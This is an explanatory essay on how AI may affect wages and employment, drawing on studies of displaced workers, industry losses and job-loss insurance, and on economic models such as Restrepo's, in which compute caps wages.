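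Some economists doubt that AI has affected the labour market much. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that firms could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks within ten years, so a sizeable effect on pay by 2025 would be surprising. AI has become far more capable since then, and the threat of automation can lower pay before firms automate anything. But his caution about how fast firms change is still a reason to look for other causes.

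Ben Zipperer and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that argues for higher pay and stronger unions, said in a May webinar that their alarm about AI and jobs was "pretty low". They described direct studies of job losses as "fairly neutral" and suspected some "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Steady employment in exposed jobs fits their view, but the fall in pay is harder to reconcile with it.

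Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, has connected AI with weak pay growth in Europe. In October 2026, inflation in the euro area was about twice the bank's 2% target, and wages weren't catching up. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), Lane said AI had not yet changed labour market trends, but firms were hiring few people, which made it harder for workers to ask for raises. He said AI's potential to replace some workers could weaken their bargaining power further and reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. His evidence is better for low hiring than for an effect of AI, which he presented only as a possibility.

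### Are weak unions the real cause?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Bivens and Zipperer argue that the debate about AI distracts from a more important cause of low pay, weak labour institutions. Since 1979, they say, American unions have declined, Congress has let the federal minimum wage lose value for long periods, and governments have tolerated high unemployment. They argue that employers can use new technology to pay less only because employers already have too much power.

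Some of the history supports them. Productivity grew quickly in the late 1990s, as the internet spread, and ordinary workers got healthy raises. The Economic Policy Institute attributes those raises to low unemployment, which made employers compete for staff. Since then, productivity has grown slowly and pay growth has been disappointing. If technology were the main cause of poor pay growth, pay should have done worst when technology was advancing fastest.

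Their argument also rests on how labour markets work. In a perfectly competitive market, a given level of employment is compatible with only one wage. If employers have power, it is compatible with a range of wages, like the range between floor and ceiling in the wage formula. Unions and laws can then raise pay a lot without reducing employment, and an employer who gains power can lower pay just as easily.

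The finding that exposed workers' pay fell while their employment held up fits this explanation. But it also fits a competitive market in which people can't easily change occupation. In such a market, lower demand for an accountant's work will mostly reduce her pay, because she would rather accept lower pay than retrain.

Timing is a harder problem for the institute's argument. American unions had been declining for decades before ChatGPT. A weak union or a low legal minimum wage could explain why a firm pays everyone badly, but not why its most exposed staff fell behind their colleagues after 2022. Before ChatGPT, employers also seemed to have the least power over the exposed workers, judging by how readily those workers left over pay. AI is the obvious candidate for what changed in their jobs in particular.

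Institutions may still affect how much workers earn after such a change. If the technician's union gets her 90% of the surplus, she earns 29 with a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 30. If AI then lowers the ceiling to 24, she earns 23.60. Without the union, her pay would have fallen from 25 to 22. She loses more with the union but still earns more than she would without it, so a union can raise pay without protecting it from a cheaper machine.

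Stronger bargaining could matter even more where AI raises output. In an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition and economic policy, a 10% rise in output comes with a 4.8% rise in total wages. Wages start at about 60% of output, so workers get only about 29% of the gain. Lane also said, in a July speech on the Bank for International Settlements website, that how much workers gain from technology that makes them more productive depends on their bargaining power and on institutions.

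In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Economic Policy Institute, November 2026), Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders point out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. A union contract that stops an employer from replacing people removes the threat that lowers their pay, at least while the contract lasts.

The institute also recommends better unemployment benefits and lower unemployment. Better benefits would help people who lose their jobs, but the Austrian reforms suggest that benefits do little for the pay of people who keep their jobs. Lower unemployment would probably do more for people in work, because it would give them other employers to go to.

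## Towns that lost their main industry: when everyone's alternatives fall together

A worker rarely knows which job she would get if she left her current one. Several nearby employers may hire people like her, but she can't tell which will have a vacancy when she needs one. Her outside option is therefore an average of what those jobs pay, weighted by how likely she is to get each one.

Suppose the water technician would be equally likely to end up in any of four other jobs, each paying 20 an hour. Her expected pay elsewhere falls to 17.50 if one of the four employers cuts its pay to 10, and to 10 if all four do. If replacing her would cost her employer 30 an hour and she gets half of the surplus, her pay drops from 25 to 23.75 in the first case and to 20 in the second.

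If she could choose freely among the four, a pay cut at one wouldn't affect her, because three jobs at 20 would remain. But she would lose just as much if pay fell at all four. Many alternatives protect her only if they don't all get worse together, and in a town that depends on one industry they often do.

### Pay in the industries that stay

Suppose an industry employs 10% of a city's workers and pays them 20% more than the city's average. If it closes and they all find ordinary jobs, average pay in the city falls by a tenth of 20%, or 2%. Economists often estimated the cost of losing an industry this way. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2012), in *Does Industrial Composition Matter for Wages?*, argue that this method leaves out how the closure affects the pay of people who never worked in the industry but might have. For example, an electrician at a bakery can ask for more pay while a nearby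 steelworks is hiring.

In their model, pay in each industry depends partly on average pay in the city, so a fall in one industry lowers pay in the others. Their estimates imply that pay in a given industry falls by roughly 0.7% for every 1% fall in the average. The initial 2% fall therefore lowers pay by another 1.4%, which lowers it by about 1% more, and so on, until the total fall reaches 2 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 6.7%.

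To test this, they used census data on 152 American cities between 1970 and 2007 to compare pay within the same industry across cities. For example, they looked at whether builders earned more in cities with well-paid factories. They adjusted for workers' education and experience and for each city's employment rate, so that the comparison would reflect the kinds of jobs a city had rather than how many.

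They found a total effect three to four times as large as the direct one. Average pay in a city that lost the industry in the example would fall by 6 or 7%, not 2%. Their conclusion gives a wider range of 2.5 to 4 times, or 5 to 8%. Pittsburgh was in roughly this position when its steel industry collapsed in the 1980s.

A city might lose its best-paying industries because it was already in decline, and that decline could also explain the lower pay. Beaudry and colleagues therefore predicted each city's losses from national trends. For example, a city with many steelworkers in 1980 was going to lose well-paid jobs whatever else happened there.

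They also compared two ways workers can lose a good alternative. A well-paid industry can shrink, or it can keep its workers but pay them less. If bargaining explains the effect, both should lower pay in other industries by the same amount. The two estimates differed by only about 10%.

Lower local spending may also explain part of the effect, since people buy fewer haircuts and restaurant meals in a city with fewer well-paid workers. In industries that sell mostly to other places, where local spending matters little, the effect was a fifth to a third smaller than in the industries that depend most on local customers, but it was still large.

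Cheaper housing made up for some of the loss. After the researchers adjusted pay for local living costs, between a third and a half of the effect remained. Cheaper housing helps renters, but for homeowners the fall in house prices is another loss at the same time as the others.

The estimate of 0.7 is compatible with the wage formula, in which a worker who gets 30% of the surplus loses 70 cents in wages when her outside option falls by a dollar. It is far larger than the wage response to unemployment benefits in Austria. But the model assumes that people look for work only while unemployed, which Beaudry and colleagues call an important limitation.

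### American towns and Chinese imports

China's exports grew enormously in the 1990s and 2000s, and American towns that made furniture or clothing faced much more cheap competition than towns that made aircraft. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) used this difference to compare 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007.

For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the number of manufacturing workers fell by about 4%. Average weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8%, although hardly any of those workers competed with Chinese factories. Pay inside manufacturing didn't fall measurably, possibly because factories kept their most productive workers, which would raise the average.

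The researchers attribute the lower pay outside manufacturing to weaker demand for local services and to more people looking for work. They don't mention bargaining, but their account fits the wage formula. Weaker demand lowers the value of a worker's service, more job seekers make her easier to replace, and the loss of factory jobs worsens her alternatives. All three reduce pay, but we can't tell from these data how much each contributed.

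The losses in a typical town were modest. According to the think tank AEI, a heavily exposed area lost about 14 more manufacturing jobs per 1,000 working-age people than a barely exposed one, but only four or five more than an area with typical exposure. The lost jobs were concentrated in particular places, however. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment rates and income per person in the exposed areas were still lower in 2019, nine years after the growth in imports had levelled off.

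Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that new jobs in exposed areas more than replaced the lost ones after 2010. Employment rates still fell further than in less exposed areas, because fewer people moved away or more moved in, and the extra population growth outpaced the extra jobs. Most of the new jobs were in relatively low-paying services, such as shops, restaurants and schools, and many went to young people and immigrants taking their first job there. The former factory workers mostly stayed and didn't fully recover their earnings.

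Factory workers in exposed areas became less likely to leave, although economists had expected them to move to places with better jobs. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, the share working in another area by 2019 was 1.6 percentage points lower, while the share working outside manufacturing in the same area was 2.5 points higher. Perhaps they couldn't afford to move once their houses had lost value. Towns that made similar goods were also losing jobs, so a furniture maker's skills may have been worth little in the places where they used to be worth most. Americans in jobs exposed to AI have also become less likely to change employers, but the reasons could be quite different.

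### Losing a job in good times and bad

The same layoff costs a worker far more when other people are losing their jobs too. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare men who left a firm when it cut its workforce by 30% or more with similar men who kept their jobs. The men who left were aged 50 or younger and had worked for the firm for at least three years.

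The men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of earnings over twenty years, compared with 2.8 years' worth when it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses come to $70,000 and $140,000. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year. In the first year, the men earned 25% less than expected if they lost their jobs while the economy was growing, and 39% less if they lost them in a recession. Ten to twenty years later, the gaps were still about 10% and 15 to 20%, respectively.

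Weaker bargaining is probably only part of the reason. Some of these men had skills useful mainly to their old employer, and some spent a long time without work. Davis and von Wachter tried to reproduce the losses with standard models of job search and bargaining, but even the most successful model produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones, and those losses differed little between good times and bad.

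Huckfeldt's explanation in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) does better on both counts. Employers raise their hiring standards for skilled jobs in a recession, so people who would have qualified a year earlier have to take less skilled work. If that is right, a worker's alternatives can get much worse even if advertised pay stays the same, because she no longer qualifies for the better jobs.

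### Why a bigger pool doesn't help

Insurance works well for house fires because only a few houses burn down in any one year. Suppose 10,000 workers each have a 5% chance of losing $40,000 in a year. If their risks are independent, about 500 will claim, and a premium of $2,000 each will cover the average cost. Claims will rarely exceed 560, so a small reserve is enough.

Now suppose they all work at the same plant, which has a 5% chance of closing. Each worker's risk and the average cost are the same as before. But if the plant closes, all the workers claim in the same year, and the insurer owes $400 million after collecting only $20 million in premiums that year.

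Most real cases lie between these two. Let σ² be the variance of one person's loss, which measures how widely it can differ from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's losses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always come together. For n people with the same σ² and ρ, the variance of the average loss is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the total loss is the sum of n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing the total loss by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average loss is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ².

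The table applies this to the workers who each have a 5% chance of losing $40,000. It shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is roughly how much the cost per member differs from $2,000 in a typical year.

| People in the pool | Independent risks (ρ = 0) | Partly shared risk (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,718 | $8,718 |
| 100 | $872 | $3,976 |
| 10,000 | $87 | $3,900 |
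| 1,000,000 | $9 | $3,899 |

If members' risks are independent, a pool of 10,000 makes the cost per member almost completely predictable. If the risks have a correlation of 0.2, a year two standard deviations worse than average costs about $9,800 per member, nearly five times the average premium. Adding another 990,000 members barely changes that.

An insurer can reduce ρ, the correlation between its customers' job losses, by also covering people whose jobs don't depend on the same plant, such as workers in other towns and industries. It can also save premiums from good years, although the plant may close before the insurer has saved enough. Neither helps much if the same cause eliminates jobs in most towns and industries within a few years.

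### Asking more for a risky job, or taking what there is

Risk can raise or lower a worker's reservation wage. Suppose the technician can choose between a safe job at 20 an hour and one with a 5% chance of a layoff each year. If a layoff would cost her 1.4 years' pay, as in good times, the risk costs her an average of 7% of her pay each year, so she should ask for about 21.40 to take the risky job. If the layoff would come in a recession and cost her 2.8 years' pay, she should ask for about 22.80. She'll ask for more if she dislikes uncertainty. A correlated risk should therefore raise her reservation wage, as long as she could take the safe job instead.

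If every job in town carries the same risk, a worker has no safe job to compare hers with and no reason to expect extra pay for the risk. After layoffs, she may also be short of money. Suppose she could start work today at 12 an hour or wait two months for a job at 18. Waiting would earn her 25% more over the first year, but if she has no savings, she can't go two months without pay. She therefore takes the job at 12, and an employer who knows she can't wait doesn't need to offer more.

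Some evidence supports the first effect. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) estimate that features of jobs other than pay account for half of the differences in what the same worker earns in different jobs. But those features include everything from a long commute to an unpleasant boss, and layoff risk may be a small part of their effect.

The city study suggests that extra pay for risk wasn't the main reason why some industries paid well, because pay in other industries fell a lot when those jobs were lost. If steelworkers' high pay had only made up for danger and frequent layoffs, their jobs would have been no better overall than anyone else's. Losing them wouldn't have worsened other workers' alternatives or lowered pay in other industries.

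In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, pay outside manufacturing also fell when jobs became scarce, whereas extra pay for risk should have raised it. So workers may be paid extra for a risk while they can still turn it down, but once jobs are scarce, the lack of alternatives seems to matter more. It is unclear how much of this is due to a lack of savings, because the Austrian benefit reforms happened while other jobs were available.

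### Paying for the insurance in advance

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a way to insure workers against machines suddenly taking most jobs. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he says the first step is to define the event precisely. His example is the share of people working or looking for work falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, and before a set date.

The next step is to split each unit of a global fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims. The first becomes a full unit if the event happens and is worthless if it doesn't, while the second does the reverse. Workers buy the first and investors buy the second.

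Suppose a unit of the fund costs $100 and the workers' claim sells for $2. The investors' claim must then cost $98, because exactly one of the two claims will become a full unit. A worker could buy claims on $10,000 of the fund for $200. If the event happens, she receives the units and can sell them to cover her living expenses. If it doesn't, she loses the $200, and the investors get their units for $98 each instead of $100.

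This solves the problem of correlated losses, where all the workers claim at once, because the assets are already in the fund and no insurer has to find the money afterwards. The investors take on the whole risk, and the price reflects how likely they think the event is.

Hanson's estimate of the price, about $300 a year to insure a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk, is harder to accept because it covers only one year's lost wages. Replacing the wage for twenty years would take about $374,000 at 5% interest, which would cost about $3,700 a year to insure, or an eighth of the worker's pay. People with low pay and no savings need this insurance most and are least able to afford it. Hanson suggests that technology companies might buy it for their staff, and cities for their residents.

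The plan also depends heavily on how the contract defines the event. A fall from 60% to 30% in the share of people working or looking for work would be a catastrophe, but Hanson's example contract would pay nothing. It also wouldn't help a town that lost its main employer while the rest of the country did well. A set of contracts with different triggers could cover more cases, but workers would have to choose among them. Hanson acknowledges that regulations may prevent anyone from selling such claims to workers, and that he has yet to persuade anyone to try the plan.

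### Topping up lower pay

In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the labour economist Ioana Marinescu argues for different kinds of support depending on whether AI causes a short spell of unemployment or a lasting shortage of jobs. For the more ordinary case, in which people lose their jobs but can find others, she proposes AI Adjustment Insurance, which combines longer unemployment benefits, training and wage insurance.

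When someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay, wage insurance pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. The United States has tried it for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying up to half the gap for up to two years. If a worker who used to earn $30 an hour takes a job at $20, the programme can add $5.

That could backfire, because if the government covers half of any pay cut, a worker has less reason to hold out for a better offer, and an employer may be able to pay her less. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the research, raises a similar worry that people might settle for poorly matched jobs and still have low pay after the support ends.

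In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with others slightly too young. Those who qualified were more likely to have a new job soon after losing their old one, and they earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. In an interview on Empiricrafting, Marinescu says that their new jobs paid no less than the ones they would otherwise have taken. They also started paying tax again sooner, which repaid the government's costs.

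But the programme was small because Congress capped its budget, so the people it helped were competing with many others who got nothing. If everyone in a town has wage insurance, it can't give them all an advantage in reaching the same vacancies first. Marinescu points to research showing that help with job searches stops working when a large share of people in one labour market receive it. The American results are therefore good evidence for insuring a small share of job seekers, but weak evidence for insuring a whole region after its main industry has gone.

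Longer unemployment benefits, by contrast, do less harm in a slump, when more people need them. In normal times they may harm the economy because people search less hard for available jobs. But when there are far more job seekers than vacancies, someone who sends fewer applications mostly leaves the job to somebody else.

### Who could pay when everyone claims

Money to support a town that has lost its main industry has to come from a source that doesn't shrink at the same time. The town's own taxes are a poor source, because revenue falls when the industry does. Hanson makes the same point about cities that plan to tax some residents to support others. Autor, Dorn and colleagues cite research finding that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services in the United States.

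A national government can easily help a single town because the rest of the country keeps paying taxes. Helping is harder when the same cause affects the whole country, especially if taxes on wages fund the support. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that automation could sharply reduce the number of people paying into social insurance just as more people need it. A government can borrow to get through a few bad years, but if the jobs don't come back, it needs a lasting source of income.

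Marinescu proposes a Digital Dividend for that case. A small sales tax on digital companies would go into a fund, and the returns would go to everyone in cash. If mass unemployment came, the government could raise the tax and extend it to the rest of the economy. Starting small keeps the cost down but would leave the fund far too small for a sudden crisis. To pay each person $1,000 a month from a 4% annual return, the fund would need $300,000 per person. Andrey Fradkin, one of the interviewers, objected that even $1,000 a month isn't enough to let people stop working, and that large job losses might come well before AI has made the country rich enough to pay more.

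If machines replaced most workers, though, the country would still produce goods and services, unlike after a war or a failed harvest. The income would go to whoever owned the machines, the land and the companies. These owners could afford to pay even if every worker claimed at once, because the change would have made many owners richer. Hanson's plan would commit investors' money beforehand by selling them a financial claim, and Marinescu's would do so through a tax.

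Both of them want to act early, partly because agreement is easier before people know who will win and lose. Marinescu worries that if governments wait, the winners will say "too bad". Brookings (2026) used the phrase "a soup, not a plan" to describe the many proposals that public anxiety about AI and work had produced in the United States by June 2026.

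## A model economy where output grows without limit and wages do not

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can do every job. Output grows without limit in the long run, but no worker earns more than the value of the compute needed to do her work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

### People, compute and two premises

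The model divides the economy into tasks. For each task, the amount of work that gets done is:

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α is the compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 50, 100 people and 5,000 units of compute together do as much as 200 people. If nobody knows how to automate the task, α is infinite and compute adds nothing.

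The first premise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. In the model, α becomes finite for every task and eventually settles at a fixed level. Every task can then be automated, though automating it may not be worthwhile. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines need. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for even a therapist's human touch, which he expects some people to call irreplaceable. His example is an AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. Such a system might be very expensive, which the model represents as a high α.

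The second premise is that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ by 2023.

Firms compete for both workers and compute, so each earns its marginal product. Nobody bargains.

### Why compute takes over the essential work

Bottleneck work is work that must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which Restrepo first called accessory work. This might include crafts, literature, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

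Suppose only people did one kind of bottleneck work, such as repairs. The number of people is fixed, while compute expands everything else, so each repair would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute needed to do it. Firms would then start using compute for repairs too. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck task, so compute ends up doing some of each.

This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, although many people take the theory to mean that two trading partners should each specialise in what they are relatively best at. When one partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices. People can still specialise in repairs, but they can't charge more for them than AI does.

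People can keep doing accessory work forever, but their pay for it won't keep rising forever. Suppose a musician earns 30 and the compute needed to replace her is worth 80. Firms leave concerts to people because they have better uses for the compute. If her pay rose above 80, replacing her would become worthwhile. If audiences kept bidding up the price of concerts without limit, concerts would by definition be bottleneck work.

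### An economy with 100 workers

A small example shows how pay can rise with compute and then level off. The economy has two tasks, paperwork and repairs, and 100 workers who can do either. Replacing one worker takes 1 unit of compute in paperwork and 50 in repairs. Output is 2√(50PR), where P and R are the amounts of paperwork and repairs, so there is no output without both.

| Compute | Who does the work | Output | Wage | Labour share |
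|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do both tasks | 707 | 7 | 100% |
| 1,250 | Compute does paperwork, people do repairs | 5,000 | 25 | 50% |
| 5,000 | The same, but automating repairs is about to pay | 10,000 | 50 | 50% |
| 495,000 | Compute does all the paperwork and 98% of repairs | 500,000 | 50 | 1% |

At first, more compute makes workers more valuable, because more paperwork makes each repair worth more. With 1,250 units of compute, one more unit adds 2 to output. Replacing a repairer would use compute worth 100, and she earns only 25. With 5,000 units, one more unit adds only 1, so replacing her would use compute worth 50, which is exactly what she now earns.

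From then on, firms divide any extra compute between the two tasks, and a repairer is worth the 50 units of compute that she saves. Output becomes:

Y = Q + 50 × 100

The 100 workers count as another 5,000 units of compute. Output used to depend on compute multiplied by labour, so more compute raised the value of each worker. Now it depends on the sum of the two, so more compute doesn't raise wages. Restrepo shows that this happens however the tasks combine at the start, provided that doubling all the inputs doubles output. In the general model, a worker doing bottleneck work earns the value of the compute needed to replace her at whichever of the tasks she can do is hardest for a computer.

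Only replacement cost limits the wage here, because firms compete for workers until pay reaches the ceiling of 50. An employer with power over wages could pay less, but no employer would pay more, even though the economy can't function without repairs.

Workers also lose the advantage of stopping work together. With 1,250 units of compute, losing one worker reduces output by about 25. If all 100 stopped, firms would have to move compute into repairs and output would fall to 1,250, a loss of 37.50 per worker. With 495,000 units, the loss is 50 per worker whether one stops or all do, and a general strike would reduce output by just 1%, which is why Restrepo writes that people wouldn't be missed.

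Low wages needn't mean low incomes, because people can also receive income from compute. If the 100 workers owned all 495,000 units in equal shares, each would receive 4,950 on top of her wage of 50. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land.

The labour share could take decades to collapse. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. If replacing a person took that much, matching eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the compute of 2023. Compute grew about a thousandfold in the 16 years before that, and at the same pace it would reach the required level 26 to 37 years after 2023. But an AI may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do a particular job. If compute stopped growing, the labour share would stop falling,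 and if growth stopped early enough, people would keep doing the repairs.

### Higher or lower than today's pay?

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they would in an economy with no compute. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there, the economy would be using its workers inefficiently, which competition rules out in this model. The proof fails if the zone also needs something scarce, such as land. In the example, the wage is 7 without compute and eventually 50 with it.

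But today's economy already has a lot of compute and many tasks that only people can do. Suppose compute in the example reaches 45,000 before anyone works out how to automate repairs. Output is then 30,000 and the wage is 150, because repairs are the bottleneck. Once repairs can be automated, output jumps to 50,000 and the wage falls by two-thirds to 50, which is still seven times what workers would earn without compute.

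In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of compute delays automation, total wages rise smoothly throughout, although some people's pay falls for a while as they leave tasks that compute is taking over. If a lack of know-how delays it, pay can jump up or down, and it always falls for people whose last remaining task becomes possible to automate. The real path could mix these two cases. When Restrepo writes that "average wages are higher in a post-AGI world", he is comparing that world with one that has no compute. The model doesn't predict whether pay will end up above or below today's level.

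The amount of compute needed to do one worker's work, α, can also change. Zhu (2026) points out in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* that if α keeps falling while the price of compute stays the same, the wage ceiling falls towards zero. In Restrepo's economy, the price of compute would rise, because more efficient AI makes each unit more useful. The table below varies α after compute has started doing both tasks.

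| Compute to replace a worker in paperwork | Compute to replace a worker in repairs | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 71 |

If AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, the wage doesn't change. It falls if AI improves only at repairs, and rises if AI improves only at paperwork. A worker's wage falls when AI improves faster at her own task than at the others.

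Wages stop growing in the model only when compute is the sole source of growth. Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does scientific research, which makes both people and compute more productive. His equation for output then implies that wages also grow without limit. For example, if compute grows by 10% a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate, technology and wages might grow by 5% a year and output by 15%. The labour share still shrinks towards zero, even though wages keep rising.

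### If some tasks always stay out of reach

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, which it mostly takes to mean the compute a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The path of wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

Machines might eventually learn to do everything, because the brain's computing power is finite. Output would then be A(K + L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is how productive they both are. This is the same kind of sum as in Restrepo's model. A worker would earn only as much as one unit of capital.

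Korinek and Suh's simulations start with a labour share of 66%, roughly that of a modern economy. With their numbers, the wage ends about 64% below where it started. That is closer to a prediction about today's pay than anything in Restrepo's model, but the size of the drop depends on the assumption that a unit of capital does exactly as much of an automated task as a worker does.

Wages collapse before machines can do everything, after about three years in the simulation where full automation takes five. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the rest and firms have to spread their capital over more tasks. With ten units of capital for each worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do ten-elevenths (about 91%) of all tasks. In one example with that much capital, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

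If there is no maximum, machines never finish, and wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Each year machines learn to do a certain share of the tasks that remain. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, which gives these results:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
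| 12% | 12% |
| 18% or more | none |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9%, because there is plenty of capital to put into the newly automated tasks. Above that rate, investment can't keep up with automation. Economies rarely grow close to 18% a year, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers.

A burst of automation can also depress wages temporarily. In a fourth simulation, machines quickly learn most tasks but only slowly learn a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover after about nine years, once the economy has built enough capital to make people scarce again. A worker who lost her income at 50 could be almost 60 by then.

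Restrepo's first premise, that every task can be automated by some date, rules out the long tail. His result is therefore closest to Korinek and Suh's case with a maximum. Their more hopeful case needs a steady supply of tasks that machines can't do, or that society chooses to keep for people.

### Firms that bid for people

Restrepo assumes that a given amount of compute can stand in for any worker at a task. Imas and colleagues instead let firms build teams from people and AIs with different strengths. A firm will bid for a worker up to the cost of the machines it could do without if it hired her. If a machine costs 1 and hiring her saves the firm 1.5 machines, it will bid up to 1.50. The highest bid sets her pay, unless her outside option is better.

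A person can be worth hiring even if AI is better at every task. In one example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, and a worker's outside option is worth 0.60. Her task skills alone are worth only 0.50 to a firm that otherwise uses only AI, so it wouldn't hire her for those. But she is also better than AI at coordinating with others. When AI's coordination is at the lowest level in the example, this adds about 0.14, so the firm can offer her up to 0.64. As AI gets better at coordinating, her advantage shrinks and she eventually leaves.

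In the small economy of coders and writers, two coordinators join the original twelve workers. Before AI, the coders and writers earn 4.15 and the coordinators 2.41. When an AI about as capable as the average person arrives, nobody loses their job, but pay falls to 2.90 for the coders and writers and 1.30 for the coordinators. When AI gets better than everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordinating, pay falls to 0.39 and 0.48 respectively, so the coordinators now earn the most even though they were the weakest coders and writers. Everyone earns more than the outside option of 0.25 but less than the cost of running one AI, which is still 1.

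Because the highest bid sets pay, even a small employer can hold wages up. Imas and colleagues show that if large AI firms drive such employers out of business, pay can drop suddenly to the outside option. This can happen because AI firms have become better organised, even if AI's skill at individual tasks hasn't changed. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, a sudden drop happens when AI learns a worker's last task.

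The outside option is a fixed number in the model. That is probably too optimistic if AI changes the whole economy, since workers in towns that lost an industry often saw their alternatives get worse too.

### What AI suppliers charge

So far, competition has kept the price of AI close to its cost. If a supplier can charge more, replacing a worker with AI costs more, so her wage ceiling rises.

Zhu calculates the wage ceiling for office work that AI can fully take over by multiplying the hourly rental price of an AI chip by the hours of chip time needed to do one hour of the work, then adjusting for any difference in productivity. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 cost $2 to $5 an hour on demand and about $1.50 on a long contract. Zhu assumes that an hour of skilled office work takes about one hour of chip time, which puts the ceiling at $2 to $5 an hour. For simple work that a small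 model can do, the ceiling would be 10 cents an hour at a rental price of $2.

These ceilings are very rough. Zhu gives no source for the assumption about chip time, and the prices are two years old. People training AI models through Mercor were still getting $16 an hour in late 2025, so either AI couldn't fully replace them or firms hadn't yet adopted it. Rental prices also don't show the size of the markup. They may include profits for both the chip maker and the data centre, and an AI developer can add its own.

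If an hour's worth of AI work costs $2 to supply and the only supplier charges $6, the wage ceiling is three times as high as it would be under competition. Zhu notes that a tax on compute would also raise the ceiling, while breaking up a chip monopoly or providing cheap public compute would lower it.

The supplier has no reason to leave workers their jobs, though. Suppose the water technician could earn 20 an hour elsewhere, and a machine can do her work at a cost to the supplier of 18. If the supplier charges 28, she can keep her job by asking for slightly less. But if it charges just under 20, it wins the work and still makes a profit. The markup then raises the most she can ask for only to about what she could earn elsewhere. She benefits only if the supplier can't set a separate price for her job and would rather keep charging other customers 28 than lower its price to win her work.

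Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, similarly find that displaced workers' outside options limit what a monopolist can charge for the use of its AI. They also describe a "double harm" in which workers' real wages may fall when cheap AI arrives, and the same workers lose again when the supplier raises its price. By then, higher AI prices raise costs for firms that depend on AI and discourage new firms from starting up, but no longer protect the workers' old jobs.

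A markup across the whole economy may not help workers either. Suppose suppliers in the economy with 100 workers add 44% to the price of AI only when it is used for repairs. The wage rises from 50 to 60 because repairs become more expensive relative to everything else. If they add 44% to the price of all AI, the wage stays at 50. Firms can't pay more for AI than it adds to output, so the markup comes out of what the owners of compute receive.

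Lehr and Restrepo (2025) consider AI companies that care about more than profit. In the short run, a company that puts a stable labour market first should charge more than the most profitable price, especially if its AI may displace people on low incomes. But a company that weighs its profit against everyone's welfare should charge closer to cost, because the gains from cheaper AI outweigh the harm to displaced workers.

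*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares competition with monopoly. In its model, some workers do tasks that AI can also do, and others have the skills to build AI. As long as firms use both AI and people for the same tasks, the first group's wage has to equal the price of AI. A monopolist keeps that price up by producing less. The table shows a simple version with equal numbers of both kinds of worker and AI that is four times as productive as when it first became worth using.

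| | Before AI | Competing suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Total pay of workers AI can replace | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Total pay of workers who can build AI | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| Supplier's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |

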